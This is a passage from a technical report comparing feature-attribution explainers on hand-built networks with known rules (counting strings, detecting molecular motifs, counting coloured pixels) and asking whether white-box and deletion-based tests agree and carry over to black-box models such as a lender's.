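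Hao built two networks for this task. One, the counter network, keeps seven running totals in its memory. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's seen so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After "aaabbc", the totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the letters, and 2, 1 and 0 for the completed pairs. The network outputs "true" if it has counted at least one completed pair.

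The automaton network imitates a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to a new state with each letter. At every step, it clears everything from its memory except the current state and the latest letter. Both networks classify every string correctly, so they always give the same answer.

The string "aacb" contains the subsequence ab twice, once with each a. Hao expects the two a's and the b to get nonzero scores and the c to get zero. On the counter network, occlusion gives both a's a score of zero, because when either is deleted, the other still forms ab with the b. This is the same overlap problem as with the two income records, here in a network whose weights are all known. Each deletion effect is correct, but the heatmap doesn't show that the answer depends on there being at least one a.

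On the automaton network, occlusion goes wrong in another way. Replacing a letter with zeros sends the machine back to its starting state, so the network forgets everything it has read. A letter therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the rest of the string, read alone, would get a different answer:

| Letter replaced in "aacb" | What the network still reads | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
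| First a | acb | True | Zero |
| Second a | cb | False | Nonzero |
| c | b | False | Nonzero |
| b | Nothing | False | Nonzero |

The c gets credit although it plays no part in the rule, because replacing it also wipes out both a's. Removing the c from the string outright changes neither network's answer. The error comes from the replacement value, which the tester intends as "no letter" but which makes this network start again.

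The other explainers also gave very different results on the two networks. On the automaton, plain gradients, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave a nonzero score only to the last letter when they explained the predicted class. LRP starts from the output and divides the score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input. Hao could find no obvious pattern in the heatmaps from integrated gradients.

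Hao then ran an incremental deletion test on 100 random strings. It removes the highest-scoring letter, computes a new heatmap, and repeats until none of the four pairs remains. The table gives the average percentage of letters removed, so lower is better:

| Explainer | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Plain gradients | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
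| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result on the counter network and is hardly better than random on the automaton. Anyone who tested only one network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Removing a letter always leaves a valid string, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the difference.

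Very small changes to a network could also change its attributions. Hao built versions of the counter network whose step size, the amount added for each letter, differed by less than 0.001. These versions classified every string alike, but integrated gradients gave them visibly different heatmaps. In a network for the simpler task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, LRP often gave zeros to any opening stretch with equal numbers of both, because the counter had returned to zero and left no score to divide. This happened in 0.2% of test strings when the gates were about 98% open and in 99.8% when they were almost completely open. The network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100% between the two settings.

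Only gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched Hao's expectations, and only on the counting task. Those expectations come from the rules of the tasks, though, and some of the attributions that don't match them still correctly measure the effect of deleting a feature or the model's slope.

### Molecules with a known motif

The most thorough white-box check of this kind uses real molecules. Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and graph neural networks learn to predict properties from these graphs. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one chemical motif. One motif, Pattern 12, is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a bond to one other atom.

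The networks work like logic circuits. In each layer, every atom sends a message to its neighbours. The message is the product of three numbers, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond, so it is zero unless all three are of the required type. The receiving atom adds up its messages and subtracts a fixed amount, which lets the network test for conditions such as "at least three carbon neighbours". Later layers combine these results into more complex conditions. The biggest network has seven layers.

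The researchers checked the networks on molecules from the PubChem database. They ran each network on more than 5 million molecules without its motif, including some chosen for their resemblance to it. No network made a mistake. The number of molecules with the motif varied much more, from about 5 million for the most common patterns to only 24 for Pattern 3, so there is less evidence that the networks for rare motifs never miss one.

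The final step, or readout, turns the activity at every atom into a single answer. Let $p_i$ be the product of atom $i$'s final activities, which is positive only if all the required findings meet at that atom. The researchers built each network with two alternative readouts:

$$r_1 = \max_i p_i, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1 - \prod_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_i)\Bigr).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both readouts check whether at least one atom completes the motif, and they classified every test molecule correctly. But $r_1$ depends only on the strongest atom and can exceed 1, while $r_2$ combines all the atoms and always gives 0 or 1 on real molecules.

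The reference marks every atom that belongs to any copy of the motif. For each molecule, the researchers compute the AUROC for telling motif atoms from the rest, so 1 means that every motif atom ranks above every other atom, and 0.5 is chance. The table shows the mean over the 14 motifs and the number of motifs on which an explainer ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested:

| Explainer | Mean AUROC, $r_1$ | Mean AUROC, $r_2$ | Perfect motifs, $r_1$ | Perfect motifs, $r_2$ |
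|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradients | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |

Changing only the readout, from $r_1$ to $r_2$, raises the number of motifs on which integrated gradients scores perfectly from 1 to 11, but reduces gradient times input from nearly perfect to chance. Under $r_1$, gradients pass back only through the strongest atom, so if a molecule contains two copies of the motif, the explainer highlights only one. Many molecules contain several copies of pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, and the mean AUROC of integrated gradients on this pattern rises from 0.870 under $r_1$ to 1.000 under $r_2$.

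It is debatable whether ignoring the second copy is an error. The maximum of two equal numbers doesn't depend on both in any obvious way, and crediting both copies in the reference is a choice. Matuszek and colleagues themselves say that $r_1$ can unfairly confuse explainers.

The simple gradient methods' failure under $r_2$ is clearer. Once the motif is complete, $r_2$ is at its maximum and its slope is zero for every atom. All the atoms then tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Integrated gradients avoids this because it also measures slopes between the baseline and the input.

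All the explainers tested on molecules without the motif did almost perfectly. The test required only that no atom's score stand out from the rest, so an explainer that always returns zeros would pass. The scores also ignore the signs of the attributions, as many of the single-deletion tests did.

#### Why integrated gradients still makes mistakes

Under $r_2$, integrated gradients failed on some molecules for Patterns 1, 4 and 5. It did worst on Pattern 4, giving a perfect ranking in 964 of 1,137 molecules. That pattern's motif includes a nitrogen atom with at least three carbon neighbours, and the network uses separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four. When the nitrogen has a fourth carbon neighbour outside the motif, the network gives the right answer with or without that carbon.

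The trouble is that integrated gradients also examines molecules that are only partly there. It multiplies all the inputs by a number $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. A message is a product of three inputs, so its size becomes $\alpha^3$, and the detector for four carbons has the activity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then rises steeply to 1. Over that range, strengthening the fourth carbon raises the detector's activity and, through it, the network's output. Integrated gradients adds up these slopes, so the carbon gets a higher score than some atoms in the motif.

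#### Why the graph explainers did badly

The last three explainers in the table were designed for graphs. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction. PGExplainer trains a small network to score each bond from the final activity at its two ends. SubgraphX searches for a connected group of atoms and scores each atom only as in or out of that group.

PGExplainer scored poorly because most atoms in these networks have no activity left in the final layer, even when they belong to the motif. PGExplainer can then receive identical inputs for a bond inside the motif and a bond elsewhere, so it must give them the same score. It did well only on Pattern 12, one of the smallest motifs. Training was also unreliable. On Pattern 14, another simple motif, only one of seven runs with the best settings succeeded.

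GNNExplainer scored perfectly on Pattern 12 under $r_2$ and at chance on all the other motifs. The researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings to explain a single molecule containing Pattern 14, and none worked. They suspected that the networks' sharp decisions made the search too hard, but replacing the products with minimums didn't help either explainer.

Shapley value sampling was more reliable, and the readout hardly affected it. Its errors seem to come mostly from using too few samples. Under $r_2$, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules containing the large Pattern 3, and larger samples improved its results.

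### One rule, several implementations

Matuszek and colleagues next built a network to make integrated gradients fail. It has six layers instead of the one in the original network for Pattern 12, and four of them only pass earlier findings along. Each of these four layers keeps a finding at an atom if the atom has an active neighbour, and the network marks every atom with a bond as active. This condition is always met on a real molecule, so the extra layers change nothing.

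They do change the partly present molecules that integrated gradients examines. When the inputs are at 97% strength, each neighbour's activity is also below full strength, so raising it strengthens the finding that passes through. Neighbours outside the motif get some of the credit, and the extra layers spread it further across the molecule. The researchers also built two other versions of the network, to help PGExplainer and to hinder it:

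| Network for Pattern 12 | Layers | Explainer | Mean AUROC | Molecules ranked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | All 9,999 |
| Built against integrated gradients | 6 | Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 7.6% |
| Original | 1 | PGExplainer | 1.00 | All but a few |
| Built to help PGExplainer | 2 | PGExplainer | 1.00 | All |
| Built against PGExplainer | 3 | PGExplainer | 0.98 | 5% |

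The explainer ranked at least one atom outside the motif too high in more than nine out of ten molecules, despite a high mean AUROC of 0.97. The last column matters to users who need the complete motif.

Two small formulas reproduce the effect. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the motif is present and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ do the same for an irrelevant atom. Compare

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2 + x_2^2).$$

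The expression in brackets is 1 when $x_2$ is 0 and when it is 1, so $f$ and $g$ agree on every real input. In between they differ. At $(1, 0.5)$, for example, $f$ outputs 1 and $g$ outputs 0.75. With both features present and a baseline of zero, the explainers return:

| Explainer | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
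| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Occlusion and the Shapley value only switch features fully on or off, so they give $f$ and $g$ the same attributions. The gradient methods use the slopes between on and off, which are different for $f$ and $g$.

This is the reverse of the earlier example with two copies of one measurement, where two models agreed on all realistic inputs and integrated gradients gave both the same scores, but their deletion effects differed. Each explainer runs the model on some artificial inputs, and its scores depend on how the model behaves on them. Occlusion runs the model with one feature missing, and integrated gradients runs it on faded versions of the whole input. The more stable explainer is therefore the one whose artificial inputs the network handles more predictably.

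Integrated gradients has a property called implementation invariance, but it offers little protection against this in practice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires two networks to receive the same attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs, including impossible ones such as half an atom or 97% of a letter. Hao's networks and the two versions of Pattern 12 agree only on real strings and molecules, so the property holds but does not require their attributions to match.

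#### A more conventional graph network

The 14 networks have an unusual design, so Matuszek and colleagues also set the weights of a more common type of graph layer by hand. This network outputs "yes" if a molecule contains both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. It made no mistakes on about a million molecules, but the explainers were far less accurate. Plain gradients had the highest mean AUROC, 0.79. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and GNNExplainer each reached 0.71, SubgraphX 0.66 and Shapley value sampling 0.65, while PGExplainer was at chance. Only plain gradients ever ranked the atoms perfectly, in 3 of 9,999 molecules.

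Much of this comes from the replacement value. The network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, and the explainers represent a missing atom the same way. Masking an oxygen therefore leaves the input unchanged, so integrated gradients and Shapley value sampling give it no credit. Plain gradients did credit the oxygen, but apparently by accident, through the slopes for elements that weren't there.

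Another problem is that the network needs an atom next to the fluorine to receive its message, but that atom can be any element. Masking the atom's features leaves it in the graph, so the message still arrives. The reference counts the atom as important because it has to exist, while the explainers measure only whether its features matter. An explainer that removed the bond might find the effect. A low score in this experiment therefore often means that the explainer and the reference measure different things.

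### Transformers

The hand-set networks described here are mostly small recurrent or graph networks, while most current language models are transformers. Lee and colleagues' toolkit supports image and language transformers, but the hand-set networks they describe are for tabular data. A compiler such as Tracr can instead translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the tester knows the rule without having to assume that training produced it.

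A compiled transformer would still need a carefully chosen replacement for a deleted word, because a list of zeros can have an unintended meaning inside a network, as Hao's automaton and the oxygen atoms show. A tester can also usually write the same rule as several programs. Running an explainer on all of them would show how much its scores depend on the rule and how much they depend on the way each program implements it.

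## Do the two tests agree when run on the same model?

A tester can run a single-deletion test on a model with known workings and check whether the deletion effects match the reference attribution. They are guaranteed to match on additive models, but on other models the result depends on how the features interact, which replacement value is used and how the tester scores the match.

### Where they must agree

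Suppose the output is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i).$$

Replacing feature $i$ with $b_i$ changes only one term, so its deletion effect is

$$\Delta_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i).$$

This is also the feature's contribution relative to $b_i$. If the reference attribution uses the same replacement value, the two lists are identical. Kavak and Wachinger show that integrated gradients also returns this list, even along a curved path from the baseline to the input, because the slope for each feature depends only on that feature.

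The tests must also score the match in the same way. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) defines two scores for the same attribution. One is its correlation with the exact Shapley values, and the other, a single-deletion score, is its correlation with the absolute sizes of the deletion effects.

The two tests can disagree even when the attribution is correct and the model is very simple. Suppose the lender's model has a heavier weight on debt, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4x_3$, and the features are independent and average 0. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the exact attribution is $(3, 2, -4)$, which gets a perfect 1 on the first score. It fails the other test badly, because the sizes of the deletion effects are $(3, 2, 4)$ and their correlation with the attribution is −0.79. The tests disagree only because the sizes leave out the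 signs of the deletion effects, while the attribution keeps its signs.

If features interact in the model, the tester needs a rule for dividing the interactions in the reference. The two tests agree by definition if the reference is the deletion effects, and they generally disagree if it is Shapley values, which split each interaction among the features involved.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

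*AttributionLab* (2023, revised 2024) compares perturbation scores with a known answer on the same network. The researchers set the weights by hand because a trained network may not use the features its designers had in mind. To demonstrate this, they drew a picture for each of two classes. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge. The second had a circle in the centre and another near the bottom-right edge.

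A network trained on these pictures classified both correctly. The researchers then split each picture in two, separating the central shape from the edge shape. The network classified both edge shapes correctly but only one of the two central shapes, which is no better than chance. Two pictures aren't a realistic training set, but the result shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the designed features. The researchers discovered this by deleting shapes, so part of their case for white-box checks depends on a deletion test.

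The main hand-set network takes as input pictures with four patches on a very dark grey background, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. Each patch has its own colour, but about half of its pixels, chosen at random, show the background. The network has to name the colour with the most pixels.

It first checks every pixel for each target colour. For a whole number $v$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(v - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - i - 1)\bigr)$$

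is 1 if $v$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}(v)$ from $I_{>N-1}(v)$ therefore gives 1 only when $v$ is exactly $N$. A colour detector runs this check on the red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces a negative total with zero. It outputs 1 only if all three values match.

Later layers add up the detections, so each colour's logit is the number of pixels of that colour. A final step converts the four logits into probabilities. The reference attribution gives 1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other three colours and 0 to the background.

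Trained networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers added a mode that imitates this. In this mode, extra detectors switch on wherever a pixel is neither a target colour nor the background colour. Random connections carry the detectors' activity into the counting layers, so even one black pixel can disturb the counts.

### Which explainers passed

The researchers scored each attribution by $F_1$, which combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average size of the scores on those pixels, after rescaling so that the largest possible score is 1. An explainer passed if its $F_1$ was at least 0.5:

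| Explainer | Setting | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | All coloured pixels, signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
| LIME | Regions from the Felzenszwalb program | Fail |
| LIME | Regions from Quickshift | Pass, but fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Regions from SAM | Pass, also at 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | True background as baseline | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Black as baseline | Fail |
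| Occlusion | True background as replacement | Pass |
| Occlusion | Black as replacement | Fail |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Positive pixels only | Pass |

DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. For LIME, the result depended on the program that divided the picture into regions, since LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score. The last three explainers detect only evidence for a class and produce blurry maps, so the researchers compared them with a smoothed reference.

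The check is easy to pass. An attribution that gives every pixel a score of 1 has perfect recall, and its precision is the fraction of the picture that is coloured, so it would pass whenever at least a third of the pixels were coloured. The researchers treat the check only as a way to catch bad explainers, because one failure disproves a claim that an explainer works on every network of a given kind, while one pass leaves the other networks untested.

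The background colour differs from black by only 20 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, but a black baseline still makes every background pixel differ from its baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies that difference by slopes measured on colours the network was not built for, so background pixels get a mix of positive and negative scores. With the true baseline the difference is zero, so each background pixel gets exactly zero whatever the slopes are, and part of the correct answer comes from the choice of baseline.

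The occlusion result is the study's closest comparison of this report's two tests, because occlusion scores are the effects of deleting features, in this case overlapping squares of 5 by 5 pixels. These effects agreed with the reference well enough to pass when the replacement colour was right but not when it was black, although the network, pictures and reference were the same.

### Do perturbation scores rank explainers correctly?

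The researchers next ranked eight explainers by $F_1$ and compared this ranking with those from three perturbation scores. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds pixels in order of their attribution scores. The other two are incremental deletion and sensitivity-$n$. The published rank correlations are much higher without the erratic mode, but the rankings in the paper's appendix give different values:

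| Perturbation score | Erratic mode, published | Erratic mode, recalculated | No erratic mode, published | No erratic mode, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Incremental deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-$n$ | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both versions show better agreement without the erratic mode, which seems to confirm that unfamiliar colours mislead perturbation scores. However, removing the mode also changes which pixels the $F_1$ ranking counts as correct, from only those of the winning colour to all coloured pixels. IBA, which looks only for positive evidence, falls from second place to last.

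Incremental deletion ranks the eight explainers in the same order for both networks, so its apparent improvement comes entirely from the change in the $F_1$ ranking. If we compare both sets of perturbation rankings with the second $F_1$ ranking, the correlation hardly changes for sensitivity-$n$ (0.40 to 0.43) and rises noticeably only for insertion (0.50 to 0.76). This comparison is rough, since the attributions may also differ between the networks. Even the rise for insertion could be chance, because the correlation between random rankings of eight explainers has a standard deviation of 0.38. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the second network still has the erratic mode.

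These numbers are therefore poor evidence of how much unfamiliar colours distort a ranking. Such colours can certainly distort individual outputs, because the researchers built the network to react to them.

### What this implies for single deletion

All three perturbation scores change many pixels. Sensitivity-$n$ includes single deletions, but only as the smallest of the set sizes it averages over, which go up to all 50,176 pixels. The erratic mode would directly affect a single-deletion test, because replacing one background pixel with black can change the output even though the reference assigns that pixel a zero.

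Even with the correct background colour, a single-deletion test wouldn't reproduce the reference exactly. If the test measures the winning colour's logit, deleting a pixel of that colour has an effect of 1, but deleting a pixel of any other colour has an effect of 0, while its reference value is −1.

Measuring the probability brings in the other colours, but unevenly. Suppose the four colours have 100, 98, 50 and 20 pixels:

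| Deleted pixel | Reference score | Effect on the winner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Winning colour | 1 | 0.15 |
| Second colour | −1 | −0.07 |
| Third or fourth colour | −1 | Practically 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 |

In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the correlation between these two columns is about 0.81, so the reference itself would not get a perfect score. If the winning colour leads by 50 pixels, deleting one pixel changes the probability by less than $10^{-21}$. Ordinary software rounds this to zero, which leaves the correlation undefined. Incremental deletion still works because it eventually removes enough pixels to change the winning colour.

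An experiment on a second network in *AttributionLab* comes closer to testing one pixel at a time. This network counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give an output of 10. *AttributionLab* removed or added pixels one by one and recorded whether each step changed the output. The rankings from insertion, incremental deletion and sensitivity-$n$ had correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 with the $F_1$ ranking.

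This near-perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the perturbation scores use the same information as the reference. A step changes the output exactly when the pixel is white, and the reference marks exactly the white pixels. The researchers had a good reason to record only whether the output changed, since the sign of the ordinary deletion effect varies between pictures. With 90 white pixels, the output is 0 and deleting one raises it to 29, so the effect is −29 and the correct attribution would have a correlation of −1 with the deletion effects. With 100 white pixels, the correlation would be +1.

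### Testing the scores on decision trees

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, do include a single-deletion score. They give each perturbation score an attribution that they consider perfect, and see whether the result is perfect too. Their models are decision trees that read the pixels of a picture and predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses it contains. Each dataset has 52,000 pictures, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured ones. The averages over 2,000 validation pictures were:

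| Score | Black background | Textured background | Value treated as perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.775 | 0.487 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.787 | 0.298 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 0.219 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | 86 million | 0 |

Region perturbation is a form of incremental deletion that removes patches. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four scores is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the lower results for textured backgrounds mainly to unfamiliar inputs, since a black patch stands out more there.

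However, their reference attribution is questionable. It credits each pixel that the tree tests on the way to its answer, and bases the amount on impurity, a measure of how varied the training cases are at that point in the tree. Impurity describes the training data rather than how deleting a pixel changes a particular prediction.

For example, suppose a lender's decision tree outputs 10 for anyone with high income, 6 for someone with low income and low debt, and 0 for someone with low income and high debt. Half of the training applicants have high incomes, and half of the rest have low debt. The impurity, measured by variance, is 16.75 where the tree tests income and 9 where it tests debt, so the "perfect" attribution gives income more credit. For an applicant with low income and low debt, the output is 6. Switching to high income changes it by 4, and switching to high debt changes it by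 6. The single-deletion test correctly ranks debt first, so it would mark the "perfect" attribution as wrong.

With images, the tree may test a pixel that is already black. The reference gives that pixel credit, but replacing it with black has no effect. Infidelity also requires scores in the units of the output. Impurities aren't in those units, so infidelity couldn't be zero even if their proportions were right. Region perturbation measures an average drop in output, and its best possible value depends on the model, so there is no reason to expect it to be 1. The study shows that deletion scores disagree with this particular reference, but not that the deletion scores are wrong.

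Disagreements between the two tests are even harder to interpret with trained classifiers. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer (2025) trains classifiers on artificial time series in which the informative stretch is known, and compares a perturbation score with how well attributions locate that stretch. Baer expects the two to agree, because removing a feature that distinguishes the classes should harm the prediction. But a trained classifier may rely on only part of the informative stretch, like the network that ignored the central shapes. The perturbation score could then be right about the classifier even when it disagrees with the location test.

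### Are the scores reliable without an answer key?

Most trained networks have no reference. A tester can still check whether a score gives consistent results, which is necessary for a good measure but doesn't prove that it measures the right thing. Tomsett and colleagues did this in 2019 for single deletion and incremental deletion. Their network classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They tested four explainers and an edge detector on 10,000 pictures, deleting the same 100 randomly chosen pixels from each picture, one at a time.

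The average correlation between attribution scores and deletion effects was close to zero for every explainer, though the edge detector did worst. Tomsett and colleagues then asked whether the test ranked the explainers in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance, and which researchers often consider too low below 0.65:

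| Test | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colour, with edge detector | Random colour, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Incremental deletion, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

When the average colour replaced the deleted features, single deletion could tell explainers from an edge detector to a small extent, but was hardly better than chance at telling them from one another. Its results also agreed little with those of incremental deletion. Across pictures, the correlation between the two tests was 0.34 for plain gradients, 0.11 for gradient times input and 0.00 for SHAP.

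The low alpha may come partly from how small the deletion effects were. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the pictures, so deleting one pixel out of 1,024 would usually barely change the probability. Two of the explainers, plain gradients and deep Taylor decomposition, produced no negative scores, while the deletion effects could be positive or negative. The best explainer may also really vary from picture to picture, in which case a low alpha would be correct. Deleting larger features and measuring the change in logits would test single deletion more fairly.

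Tomsett and colleagues tried to create reference attributions by generating pictures from simple rules. This limited them to very simple models, and results on those models poorly predicted results on more complex ones.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to eight datasets and many more scores. They also found that different scores seem to measure different properties, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another, so they advise repeating the comparison for each application. One of their new scores, which deletes whole segments of a picture instead of scattered pixels, gave clearer results on large images.

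Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible as long as the tester doesn't just average them. An average of a single-deletion score and an incremental deletion score would be hard to interpret if the two have almost nothing in common.

### A proof that criteria can reverse a ranking

Noise and badly chosen replacements explain only some disagreements between scores. Shanklin and colleagues proved that rankings can reverse between infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness even when every calculation is exact. Their example has four features that are either on or off. The output is 20 when all are on, and switching a feature on never lowers it. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

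They compare three attributions. In this example, infidelity is a single-deletion test, because each change switches off one feature. Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only the two top-scoring features, and comprehensiveness the loss from removing them:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
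| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution consists of the exact deletion effects, so it is perfect on the single-deletion test, but it comes last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The second attribution scores best on sufficiency, and the third scores best on comprehensiveness. The tests disagree because the third and fourth features interact. Deleting them separately lowers the output by 2 and 1, but deleting them together lowers it by 19.

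Suppose the model's output is a lender's score for refusing an application, and deleting a feature means correcting a fault in that application. An applicant who can correct only one fault should correct the first, but one who can correct two would do better to correct the third and fourth than the first and second, which the single-deletion test ranks highest.

On an additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't disagree, because the output lost by removing the top two features and the output lost by keeping only those two always add up to the same total. Infidelity can still disagree with both, because it penalizes an attribution whose values are all ten times too large, while the other two depend only on which features rank highest.

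## Does a white-box result carry over to a black-box model?

A lender usually can't run a white-box check on the model it uses to decide loan applications, because nobody knows how that model works well enough to write down a reference attribution. The lender can only learn how well the explainer did on other models, then judge whether the result would hold for its own model.

### One failure against many passes

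*AttributionLab* sets out the logic formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, let $M(f)$ measure how well the explainer's attributions for model $f$ match the reference, and let $\gamma$ be the pass mark. The explainer is faithful across the class if

$$M(f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

A single model that falls below $\gamma$ refutes this claim. Models that pass can't prove it unless the tester tries every model in the class, which is impossible for neural networks.

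The claim that an explainer works on every model is easy to refute, and most users don't need it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems imply that the same SHAP scores can describe one model well and mislead people about another. But a lender needs the explainer to work on one particular model, and a failure on another model shows only that the lender can't assume it will.

Passes on hand-set networks don't put a statistical bound on how often an explainer fails on models in use, because designers choose these networks for having rules they can write down. With a random sample of the models in use, passes could support a claim about most of them. After 14 passes out of 14, for example, the tester could be 95% confident that the explainer fails on at most about 19% of those models.

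### Do failures on simple models predict failures on complex ones?

Carmichael and Scheirer make the stronger argument that we shouldn't expect an explainer that does poorly on their test models to do well on black boxes, because typical neural networks contain more interactions than the test models, and interactions among more features.

White-box results about interactions plausibly carry over to black-box models. For many explainers, including exact SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. If such an explainer divides the credit for $x_1x_2$ wrongly, the error remains when $x_1x_2$ is one term of a larger model, unless another error cancels it.

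The argument is weaker when the failure comes from an unusual part of a hand-set network. Plain gradients did no better than chance on some hand-set molecule networks because the output was completely flat once the motif was present. An ordinary classifier's probability also flattens out, but never completely. At a logit of 4, the final step multiplies every feature's slope by about 0.018, which shrinks the slopes but keeps their order. Trained networks also contain flat units, but it seems unlikely that every route from input to output would be flat at once.

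Matuszek and colleagues say their networks show that a failure can occur and why, but leave open how often it occurs in trained networks. They strongly caution against using their benchmark mainly to rank explainers. They also suspect that some failures could be worse in ordinary networks, where atoms outside the motif can contribute more to the messages. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its main network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

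Someone can also build a model to mislead perturbation-based explainers, so an explainer's good results on other models don't protect against a lender that wants to hide how its model makes decisions.

### Planting a cue in pictures

A compromise between hand-set and ordinary networks is to train a network on data with a planted cue, such as a watermark on every picture of one class. The trained network then resembles networks used in practice, but the tester has to show that it relies on the cue.

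Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark with planted objects. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network may predict the label perfectly without using the planted cue. They trained a network on a similar dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The network was accurate when shown either the animal or the background alone, so we cannot assume that a correct attribution would highlight only the background.

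They solve this by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, it could only guess, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test pictures would be below $10^{-43}$, so a network that does reach 95% must be using the cue.

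Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue as the cue. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured what share of the total absolute attribution fell inside the region that the cue could alter. They counted attribution in this region even in pictures without the cue, because a network can also use the cue's absence.

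The researchers expected a score close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random attribution would have scored 40%. It was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people most need help with the faint ones.

However, a correct attribution needn't give the cue 100% of the total. Suppose a watermark adds 10 to a network's score, the network answers "yes" when the score is above 5, and each of 100 other pixels adds or subtracts 0.1 more or less at random. Together, the other pixels typically shift the score by about 1, so they almost never change the answer. But the sizes of their contributions add up to 10, so an exact attribution would give the watermark only half the total. High accuracy shows that the cue determines the network's answers, but the other pixels can still affect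 its score.

### Planting a cue in text

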